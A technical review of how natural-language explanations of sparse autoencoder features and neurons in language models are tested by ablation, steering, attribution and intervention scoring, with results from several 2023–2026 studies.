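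| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a random word sequence seen earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about made-up categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the chosen features harmed performance more than ablating the controls in every task and with every autoencoder, though sometimes only slightly. With a ReLU autoencoder, which keeps every positive activation, ablating five chosen features reduced accuracy on the first task to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. The researchers ablated all the features in each set at once, so the results don't show that the model needs every one of them.

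A control is informative only if it matches the tested feature in everything else that could explain the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* matches the number of features ablated. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each single-token feature with five random features, matched for size and ablated at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features damaged the logits, while ablating the controls had almost no effect, so the size of the edit can't explain the damage. But the paper measured the logit of the tested feature's target token, which an unrelated feature is unlikely to affect.

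Measuring the change over the whole vocabulary avoids this bias. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this for features that its analysis of the model's weights linked to particular output tokens. It pairs each one with an unlinked feature that is active on the same prompt and has a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Median KL divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38 for the linked features, depending on the layer, and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the others. The comparison still favours the linked features. The size of an ablation depends on both the feature's activation and the length of its decoder direction, but the pairing matches only the length, and each prompt is the one that activates the linked feature most strongly, cut off at the peak.

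Researchers also need to measure effects on behaviour that the feature should not influence. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) divides the intended change in logits by the unintended change. When the number of ablated features increased from two to 500, this ratio fell from 5.6 to 1.4 for a standard autoencoder but rose from 8.4 to 21.8 for a redesigned one that encodes by cosine similarity. With 500 features ablated, the intended effects were about equal for the two autoencoders, so most of the difference in the ratio came from side effects.

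One further control is to repeat the ablation with a different autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* matches each feature with one from a second autoencoder, trained on the same layer from a different random start, and ablates both. If the effects on the model's output are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the comparison amounts to

$$\frac{\lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

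An effect in the same direction but half the size gives 0.25, which just passes the test. A feature that fails may still matter to the model, but the result then depends on which of two equally good dictionaries the researcher trained.

### An audit with known answers

No one knows exactly which concepts a language model represents, so it is hard to tell whether a strange ablation result comes from the feature or the test. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoids this problem with a tiny network. The network must compress 32 numbers, each standing for a concept that is absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions and then reconstruct them. It learns to represent 22 of the concepts and drops the other ten, so Bal can read the true direction of each of the 22 from its weights.

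Bal trained autoencoders with 128 features on the eight-dimensional activity. He matched each concept to the feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, ignoring the sign. Researchers commonly treat a high similarity as proof that the autoencoder has found the concept, and Bal set the bar at 0.90. He then gave the network inputs containing only one concept, ablated the matched feature, and calculated the ablation specificity:

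$$S = \frac{\text{average fall in the concept's own output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

If the concept's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the target about as much as it affects the other outputs on average. This average can hide a serious side effect. If one of the 31 other outputs changes by 0.31 and the rest don't change, the same 0.5 fall in the concept's output still gives a specificity of 50.

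Bal audited a good autoencoder, with four active features at a time, and a deliberately poor one, with 13. He later retrained both and audited them again, using software settings that make the results exactly repeatable.

| | 4 active features | 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| First audit: median specificity, all 22 matches | 168.8 | 0.0 |
| First audit: matched feature never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
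| Second audit: matches with similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second audit: of these, feature never active | 2 | 3 |
| Second audit: median specificity, matches of at least 0.90 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Second audit: 95% interval for the median | 107.0–167.4 | 22.0–105.9 |

The first audit produced zeros because, in 17 of the 22 matches, the feature was not active on any of 500 inputs containing the concept, so the ablation had nothing to remove. A specificity of zero can mean that the feature is active but has no effect, or that it was never active. Bal therefore reports every ablation result with how often the feature is active, which takes only one run of the encoder to measure.

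The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from the 17 of 22. The abstract applies this figure to features that pass the 0.90 similarity threshold, but only one of the 17 had passed it, with a similarity of 0.92. The failure of the other 16 is much less surprising because they were poor matches to begin with. Among matches that did pass, the second audit found 9% inactive in the good autoencoder and 17% in the poor one.

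The poor autoencoder's median rose from 0 to 68.3 because the second audit leaves out the poor matches and uses a newly trained autoencoder, not because any one feature improved. In the new autoencoder, 18 of 22 concepts (82%) passed the bar, compared with an average of 11% in the earlier training runs. Bal says that the exact counts changed but the qualitative finding held. That is fair for the claim that a nearly perfect match can be inactive, but results for the poor autoencoder clearly depend on the training run.

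The inactive features in the good autoencoder nevertheless had similarities above 0.999. The small network had stored some concepts as opposite directions. For example, concept 8 was almost exactly the negative of concept 1. Feature 78 lay along the same line. It was active on every input containing concept 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, but never on concept 8, because activations can't be negative. Bal's matching ignores signs, so it assigned feature 78 to both concepts.

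Ablating feature 78 therefore had no effect on concept 8. But when Bal set the feature's activation to a negative value, concept 8's output rose with a steering specificity of 310. The same pattern occurred in all five opposite pairs across the two autoencoders, with steering specificities from 143 to 310. In these cases, steering along the direction is clearly enough to produce an effect, even though the network doesn't need the feature on the relevant inputs. However, the encoder never produces negative activations, so the result is better evidence about the direction than about the feature as the autoencoder uses it.

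A first test on a real model gave less clear results. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matching features in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. The concepts' true directions in that model are unknown, so he estimated each one from the difference in average activity between eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features was never active. With so few cases, the true rate of inactive matches could be from under 1% to 58%. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so ablating the typical matched feature affected its own concept only slightly more than the others.

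### Checking cheap estimates by ablation

Ablating features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, which is slow for a dictionary of a million features. Attribution methods estimate the influence of many features at once. The simplest method multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. In the toy example, this gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, which equals the effect of the ablation. But if later layers compensate only after the feature has largely disappeared, the gradient at the original activation doesn't reflect that compensation, and the estimate stays at 2 while the true effect is 0.8.

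Averages need care as well. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the average effect of an ablation into two parts. Let $z$ be the feature's activation and $\Gamma$ the output's sensitivity to it:

$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \operatorname{Cov}(z, \Gamma)$$

The covariance can be the larger part when a feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of texts, always at 4, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.5 in those texts and 0 in all others. Removing the feature changes the output by 0.02 on average across all texts. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives $0.04 \times 0.005 = 0.0002$, which is 100 times too small. An estimate therefore has to multiply activation by sensitivity within each text before averaging.

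Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared several such estimates with measured effects. They used film reviews, GPT-2 small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the features' activations. SHAP then divided each prediction among the features. It assigns a feature its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. For a linear probe with weight $w_i$, this reduces to

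$$\phi_i = w_i\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation. The other methods were gradient times input, which uses the gradient at one point, and integrated gradients, which averages it along a path from a baseline. For a linear probe all three give the same answer, so only the second probe, a small neural network, could tell them apart.

To measure the effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each of 116 features at the last token and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the estimates and the measurements. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

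| Estimate | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them did with the measurements. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found the features the model uses. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the modest correlations in the table remained significant after correction across the full set of tests.

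SHAP may have done poorly even if its calculations were correct, because it explains the probe's predictions, while the steering test measures the language model's preference between two words. The probe may rely on information that the model doesn't use for that choice. Estimates based on the gradient of the model's own logits would avoid this mismatch, but the study didn't test them.

A second test used ablation on 100 individual sentences. SHAP values calculated for each sentence predicted the size of the ablation effects much better than values averaged over 2,000 sentences, with mean correlations of 0.41 and −0.27 for the linear probe. Most of this advantage came from identifying which features were active, because ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, the averaged values did slightly better, at 0.29 against 0.20. The sentence-level values still predicted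 the direction of the effect better, but their correlation was only 0.14, and the gap was large mainly because the averaged values had a negative correlation (−0.31).

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change in sentiment. In one set they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", and in the other they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether the attributions could identify the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for added words and 0.52 for deleted ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may matter too, since the attributions cover only the last token, which is always next to an added word but may be far from a word deleted near the start of the sentence.

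## How is the wording of an explanation tested against an intervention?

Suppose researchers ablate a feature labelled "legal language" and the model becomes worse at continuing court documents. The model evidently needed the feature there, but the result would have been the same if the label had been "French cooking", so the ablation doesn't test the label's wording. To test it, researchers have to use the label to predict how the output will change, then compare that prediction with what the model writes under the intervention.

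This kind of test is still rare. Feldhus and Kopf's survey of evaluation methods lists ten studies that score explanations by simulation and three that score them by steering or another intervention.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues have the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature steered. A scorer then reads each text, and they compare how probable it finds the explanation after the one and after the other:

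$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $z$ is the explanation. The subject model normally generates texts from the distribution $G(x)$, and under the intervention it generates them from $G_I(x)$, so $g$ is a normal text and $i$ is a steered one. The scorer $M$ assigns probability $p_M(z \mid i)$ to the words of the explanation when given $i$. The outer average is over prompts.

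For example, if the explanation is "legal terms", the scorer might give it a log probability of −8 (about 0.03%) after a normal continuation about a delayed meeting, and −6 (about 0.25%) after a steered continuation in which a court delays the meeting. The difference is 2, so the explanation is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable after the steered text. The low absolute probabilities don't matter, because any phrase is an unlikely continuation of a text, and the subtraction removes any advantage a common phrase has over a rare one.

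It may seem backwards to predict the explanation from the text when the explanation is supposed to predict the text. For a scorer with consistent probabilities, Bayes' rule makes the two equivalent:

$$\log\frac{p(z \mid i)}{p(z \mid g)} = \log\frac{p(i \mid z)}{p(i)} - \log\frac{p(g \mid z)}{p(g)}$$

The right-hand side is how much the explanation helps to predict the steered text, minus how much it helps to predict the normal text. Real language models are only roughly consistent in this way, but the equation is a good reason to read $S$ as a test of prediction.

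The prompts come from texts that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues take 40 passages of 64 tokens for each feature, eight from each fifth of the range of peak activations, and keep 30 for scoring and 10 for writing the explanation. They cut each passage off at the first token where the feature is active. The feature therefore has no effect before the cut, and an intervention that starts at the last token of the prompt covers everything the feature does. The subject model then writes up to eight new tokens, with the steering strength set to reach a chosen KL divergence.

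The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before its training as a chat assistant, because base models tend to give better calibrated probabilities. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, each a short passage followed by a statement of what the passage contains more of. For instance, "My favorite food is oranges" is paired with "fruits and vegetables", and a passage about inequalities that ends in "4" is paired with "numbers". Researchers put the explanation where the examples have their statements and read off the probability the scorer gives it, so the scorer doesn't need to generate an answer.

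Sampling adds noise to the score, because each of the 30 prompts gets only one normal and one steered continuation. If the gains on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 3, the average would have a standard error of about 0.55, so a score of 2 would be clearly above zero but a score of 0.5 would not. The average can also hide an uneven effect, since gains of 20 on three prompts and none on the other 27 give $S = 2$, as do gains of 2 on every prompt. Scores are also hard to compare across explanations of very different lengths, because the log probability of an explanation is a sum over its words and a longer explanation has more terms that can raise or lower the score.

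The same formula works for ablation. Paulo and colleagues hold the feature's activation at zero while the model writes, and add the reconstruction error back. Each prompt is cut to end at a token where the feature is active, so there is always something to remove. But the expected sign of the score changes. If the feature promotes legal terms, removing it should make them rarer, so the explanation "legal terms" should get a negative score. To get a positive score, an explanation would have to describe what the model writes instead, which may have no consistent theme.

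### Random features and shuffled explanations

Two baselines help to interpret the scores. The first uses an autoencoder with 131,072 random directions and keeps only the 50 most active at each token. It tests whether steering along a random direction would have an effect that a model could describe. For the second, Paulo and colleagues shuffled the explanations between features. If steering merely made the text strange, and strange text made every explanation more probable, the shuffled explanations would gain as much probability as the real ones.

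At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained features scored higher than the random ones, and the real explanations scored higher than the shuffled ones. The advantage over random features grew with steering strength, so within the range tested, stronger steering did not simply make every direction easy to describe.

Scores were low in the early layers and rose towards the end of the model, while random directions scored poorly even in late layers. Paulo and colleagues think scores probably rose because later layers are closer to the output. Every feature was steered to about the same KL divergence, so weaker effects can't explain the low early scores. Steering an early feature changes the next-token probabilities about as much as steering a late one, but the changes are harder to summarise in a phrase. An early feature may supply information that later layers combine with other information before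 it affects any word, and a test that ends after eight tokens suits features that affect word choice directly.

### Writing an explanation from the effects

Paulo and colleagues generate output-side explanations for intervention scoring by giving the explainer the ten reserved prompts and, for each one, the next tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention, with the size of each increase. In one worked example, steering raises the probability of "4" by 0.11 after "Given 4x is less than 10," and that of "one" by 0.14 after "For some reason". The sample explanation given for this example is "numbers".

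Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to gather such evidence without any activating text. VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, needs no run of the model at all. A language model turns its final vector into logits by normalising it and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. VocabProj does the same with the decoder direction:

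$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The feature promotes tokens with high entries in $w$ and suppresses tokens with low entries. Suppose "war", "battle" and "garden" have the rows $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the decoder direction is $(2,0)$. Without normalisation, the entries are 4, 2 and −2, so the feature promotes words for conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes the explanation.

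VocabProj treats the decoder direction as if it went straight to the output. This is nearly true for a feature in the last layer, but many layers may transform an early feature's direction before it reaches the output.

TokenChange does run the model, on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens. It clamps the feature to a high activation $m$ and records the average change in each token's logit over all $n$ positions:

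$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,\,p}\Big[\ell_t(x,p \mid a_i = m) - \ell_t(x,p)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_t(x,p)$ is the logit of token $t$ at position $p$ of prompt $x$. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. These changes come from a real intervention, so they include the effects of whatever later layers do with the feature.

A drawback of averaging logits is that it can give a high rank to tokens the model will almost never write. If a token has a probability of one in ten million and its logit rises by 5, it becomes about 150 times as likely, which is still very unlikely, but it would rank above a common word whose logit rises by 1. Paulo and colleagues' prompt lists gains in probability separately for each context, which keeps the explainer focused on words the model might write.

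It can also help to describe a feature's input and output sides together. One feature in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paper is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Either description alone would mislead, but together they fit phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-side and output-side (VocabProj) explanations of 100 Gemma 2 2B features by hand, using only explanations that had passed their tests. The two matched in 41% of cases. In 23% the output-side explanation was a more general version of the input-side one, in another 23% the two described different aspects that fitted together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

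Output-side evidence can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia had listed as never active and built prompts from the token lists that VocabProj and TokenChange produced for them. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successes needed only a start-of-text marker and one token from the lists. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so a success shows that the feature can be active and gives an example, but isn't strong evidence that the explanation would predict its activation in ordinary text.

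### Roles that appear only in the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* extends this idea to a feature's whole role in the model, using only the weights. It uses the same projection as VocabProj for the output side. For the input side, it compares the feature's encoder weights with the vectors the model first assigns to tokens, to list the tokens likely to activate the feature.

The paper then measures how often the output-side list is coherent enough to name. It counts a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in each layer met this standard in Gemma 2 2B, and 26% did in Gemma 2 9B. The thresholds are partly a convention, since each is the median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. But if roughly three-quarters of features lack a coherent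 token list, an explainer given only that list will often have to invent a theme.

In the Gemma models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, the share of semantic features is highest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate vectors, many early features have a coherent input list but almost none have a coherent output list. By the last layer, over half have a coherent output list. VocabProj is therefore the wrong method for explaining an early Llama feature, and a poor explanation from it is weak evidence about the feature.

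Some features mainly affect attention, the mechanism through which a token collects information from earlier tokens. Each attention head (one of several such units in a layer) computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and a larger product means more attention. The paper projects decoder directions into these vectors for the next layer. With feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side, the score is

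$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors. A feature can make a token look for a particular kind of earlier token, or make its own token attract attention, without promoting any word.

The researchers checked these roles by ablation. They picked features that, according to the weights, direct nearly all their attention to ten or fewer other features. They paired each with a control feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Ablating the chosen features changed the attention at that token far more than ablating the controls, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000. For features that attract attention, the ratios were 9 to 37. "Makes the model look back for the subject of the sentence" could be a correct explanation of a feature that directs attention, but a scorer would have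 trouble recognising it from eight tokens of output.

### Rating the text for the named concept

A more direct test has a judge read the steered text and decide whether it contains what the explanation names. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use this for one of their four measures of how well a description fits a feature. They call it faithfulness. The subject model continues random texts from a large dataset while its feature is set to various multiples of the highest activation they have observed. In a separate run, the feature is set to zero. GPT-4o mini rates how strongly each continuation expresses the concept, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. If $R_k$ is the share of continuations with the concept at the $k$-th multiple and $R_0$ is the share at zero, then

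$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\left(\max_k R_k - R_0,\; 0\right)}{1 - R_0}$$

Suppose 5% of the continuations mention the sea when the feature is set to zero, and 10%, 24% and 15% mention it at three steering strengths. The faithfulness of the explanation "the sea" is $(0.24 - 0.05)/0.95 = 0.20$. A score of 1 would mean that at some strength every continuation mentions the sea.

This test depends almost entirely on the effect of steering, even though it compares steering with ablation. An autoencoder feature is inactive on most random text, so setting it to zero usually changes nothing, and $R_0$ is close to the rate in the unedited model. A low score is therefore not evidence that ablating the feature would have little effect on texts where it is active.

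If the judge wrongly sees the concept in a fixed share of the texts that lack it, the expected score at a given strength doesn't change, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor. Missed cases do lower the score. In the example, a judge that overlooks a fifth of the real mentions would lower it from 0.20 to about 0.16.

Taking the best strength has the opposite effect. Suppose a feature has no influence on the concept, which appears in 5% of texts at every setting, and the researchers sample 20 texts at each of four strengths. The highest of the four observed rates would average about 10%, so the feature would appear to have a faithfulness of roughly 0.05. Sampling more texts per strength, or drawing a second sample at the strength that scored highest, would remove most of this error.

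For autoencoder features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness was low for descriptions from every source. The table also gives clarity, which measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do.

| Source of the description | Clarity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most strongly activating texts, improved prompt | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.21 |
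| Words typical of the activating texts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The projection, which is close to VocabProj, gives the best predictions of what steering does and the worst predictions of what activates the feature. The other methods differ considerably in clarity but score about the same on faithfulness. Using GPT-4o as the explainer instead of a small Llama model raised clarity from 0.51 to 0.61 but faithfulness only from 0.15 to 0.17. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised clarity but did not change faithfulness. Better descriptions of a feature's input don't seem to lead to better predictions of its output.

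Differences of a few hundredths mean little here. In another comparison by Puri and colleagues, the Neuronpedia descriptions scored 0.17 for faithfulness instead of 0.21, with the other three measures unchanged. Individual neurons scored about 0.01, but this doesn't show that they have less influence than autoencoder features, because the researchers multiplied each neuron's current activation, which is often small on random text, while they set autoencoder features to multiples of their maximum activation.

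The results also depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on 93% of the texts without the concept and 79% of those that clearly had it, but on only 45% of the texts in between. Steered text may well fall in between more often than ordinary text, for example when the concept appears as a stray word in a sentence about something else. Puri and colleagues didn't check whether the steered text was grammatical or made sense. They acknowledge that the measure fails for features that suppress a concept, since a concept that already appears in few texts can hardly become rarer.

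In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to compare free descriptions with a structured language that builds each explanation from fixed parts. On 100 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, they found the structured descriptions about as accurate overall as ordinary sentences, but they don't report statistical support for the faithfulness comparison. The explainer wrote both kinds of description from activating texts, so it had no evidence about the output.

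### An agent that repairs both sides

These tests score an explanation but don't improve it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that uses the scores to decide what to fix. For each feature, DAFI writes three statements: what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, if a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the third statement might be that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

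DAFI scores the output-side statement against the tokens whose logits change under steering. A judge picks out the tokens that match the statement. The score is calculated by adding up the logit increases of the matching promoted tokens, subtracting the decreases of the matching suppressed tokens, and dividing the result by the total increase of all promoted tokens. Suppose steering raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1.5. The statement "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely" and scores $5/6 = 0.83$. "Words for an animal's character" also matches "fierce" and scores $(5 - 1.5)/6 = 0.58$. Both statements pass the threshold of 0.5.

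Subtracting suppressed tokens should penalize broad statements, but this works only if those tokens have enough weight. In this example, "English words" matches everything and scores $(6 - 1.5)/6 = 0.75$, which is higher than the score of the reasonable statement about character.

The input-side statement must pass two tests, one on texts that should activate the feature and one on similar texts that shouldn't. A judge rates the connection between the two sides from 1 to 5. When a score is too low, the agent changes the part responsible. If texts that should activate the feature don't, it narrows the statement and writes new texts. If the output score is low, it looks at more of the changed tokens, tries other steering prompts or rewrites the statement. The agent can repeat this for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version.

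The table compares DAFI with two specialised methods and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on features of Gemma 2 2B. SAGE is an earlier agent that refines only input-side explanations.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Connection (1–5) | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
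| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13,296,000 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

The gap between 66.7% and 27.8% overstates how much better DAFI's explanations are. DAFI's agent repeatedly revises its explanation to raise this score, while TokenChange produces only one. DAFI also uses over 150 times as many tokens. It scores each explanation on the same token changes used to write it, and it can replace the steering prompts as one of its repairs. Its score therefore measures how well an explanation summarises a chosen set of effects. Paulo and colleagues use a harder test because they write explanations from one set of prompts and score them on another.

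A second experiment avoids part of this problem by measuring how useful DAFI is for steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and used DAFI's results to choose which features to steer with. Averaged across the different numbers of pairs they kept, the steering scores were 23% higher than with no selection and 31% higher than with an existing filter based on output effects. The scores came from AxBench rather than DAFI, so they are better evidence that DAFI's explanations contain something true about the output.

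For 215 of 250 features, both the input-side and the output-side statements passed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to help sort these features by how the two sides relate. In 29%, both sides expressed the same concept, as with a feature that is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64%, the concepts were different but connected, such as tourism and the names of destinations like Malibu and Puglia. In the remaining 7%, they found no connection, as with a feature that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

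The share of features with matching sides is lower than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 41%, but the two teams defined their categories differently, and the sides of a "connected" pair can be only loosely related. For example, a feature active on "alone" that promotes "horrible" and "disgusting" counts as connected because isolation evokes bad feelings. Language models are good at finding a link between almost any two topics, so the 7% may be too low.

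GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts matched those of DAFI's own judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87% of the output-side statements and 80% of the connections. On a sample of 40 features, two human researchers agreed with 95% and 92.5% of the verdicts on connections. They didn't check the output score.

### Steering until anything is easy to describe

Very strong steering makes the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, and normalisation explains why. Models of this kind normalise the vector before each layer reads it, so what a layer adds stays limited however large the vector becomes. If the steering amount $\alpha$ is large enough, $\alpha d_i$ outweighs everything else in the final vector. The last normalisation then removes the size and leaves only the direction:

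$$W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x + \alpha d_i) \;\to\; W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The right-hand side is the VocabProj list. It no longer depends on the prompt, so an explanation that names the token at the top of the list would get an excellent score, even though the feature may not have that effect at its normal activations. Matching the KL divergence keeps the steering strength well below the level where this happens. FADE has no such limit and takes the best result at any strength, so a high faithfulness score needs to be checked against the text it is based on.

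### Effects that have no name

Some effects are real at ordinary strengths but can't be described in a short phrase. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can describe only what tokens from the vocabulary can express, which leaves out, for example, features that track a token's position. Intervention scoring has a similar restriction, because its prompt presents every explanation as something the passage contains more of. An explanation like "ends the sentence sooner" doesn't fit that prompt the way "numbers" does, although a person could easily check it.

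Other effects change with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues found this for features that help copy a word from earlier in the text. Because TokenChange averages over prompts, the effect of such a feature hardly shows in its list. An explainer given each context separately might detect that the promoted word always appeared earlier in the prompt. Averages can also hide reversals. In studies that Hoang and colleagues cite, steering pushed the output in the opposite direction from the intended one on some inputs.

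None of these scores penalises an explanation for omitting side effects. If steering a feature adds legal terms to the output and also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the explanation "legal terms" still gets full credit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites a case in which steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but damaged unrelated abilities. The paper tries to predict, before anyone steers a feature, how stable its effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to other outputs. The general procedure can carry over from one model to another, but the paper distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the same statistics are predictive in every model.

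## Do explanations that score well on fuzzing also pass causal tests?

Explanations that score well on fuzzing do not reliably pass causal tests. An explanation written from activating texts can score well on fuzzing and still fail to name what steering changes. Explanations written from the effects of steering usually predict those effects better. It is harder to say how often an explanation does well on fuzzing but fails a causal test, because only one of the five main comparisons put the same explanation through both. Of the others, two used methods related to fuzzing, one compared two different explanations of each feature, and one used no written explanations.

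### An early warning from neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the explanations that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons in Bills and colleagues' project. They drew 300 from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 on the project's own simulation measure, the top 0.6%.

Their input-side test was similar to fuzzing but stricter, and it worked in two directions. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on that word or phrase. Then they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. On average, neurons were active on 64% of the words or phrases that fit their explanations, and the explanations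 covered 50% of the sequences that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another.

The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information. They were just much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested. Huang and colleagues give a small example of how that can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones exposes the error is

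$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The explanation would almost certainly get a perfect score, even though half of its predictions are wrong. Fuzzing with random wrong markings misses the same errors, so a test that generates its own examples is more demanding.

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record the neuron's activation. The model then reads "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, with $s$ as the first prompt, $b$ as the second, $z$ as the value that neuron $a$ has on $s$, and $\tau$ as a function that reads off the model's answer, the swap succeeds if

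$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

The left side is the answer to $b$ with the neuron's value replaced, and the right side is the normal answer to $s$. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the two match.

A single neuron rarely carries a whole concept, so they tested groups. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had explained them with the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped random neurons and neurons whose activations correlated with the concept's words in the test prompts.

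Using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers. There, the explanations did better than random choice but still far worse than the correlation method.

The correlation method helped to find the neurons that matter. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The method uses only input-side information (which words activate which neurons), and the written explanations had evidently lost much of it. So the experiment is evidence against GPT-4's 2023 explanations, and much weaker evidence against input-side information in general.

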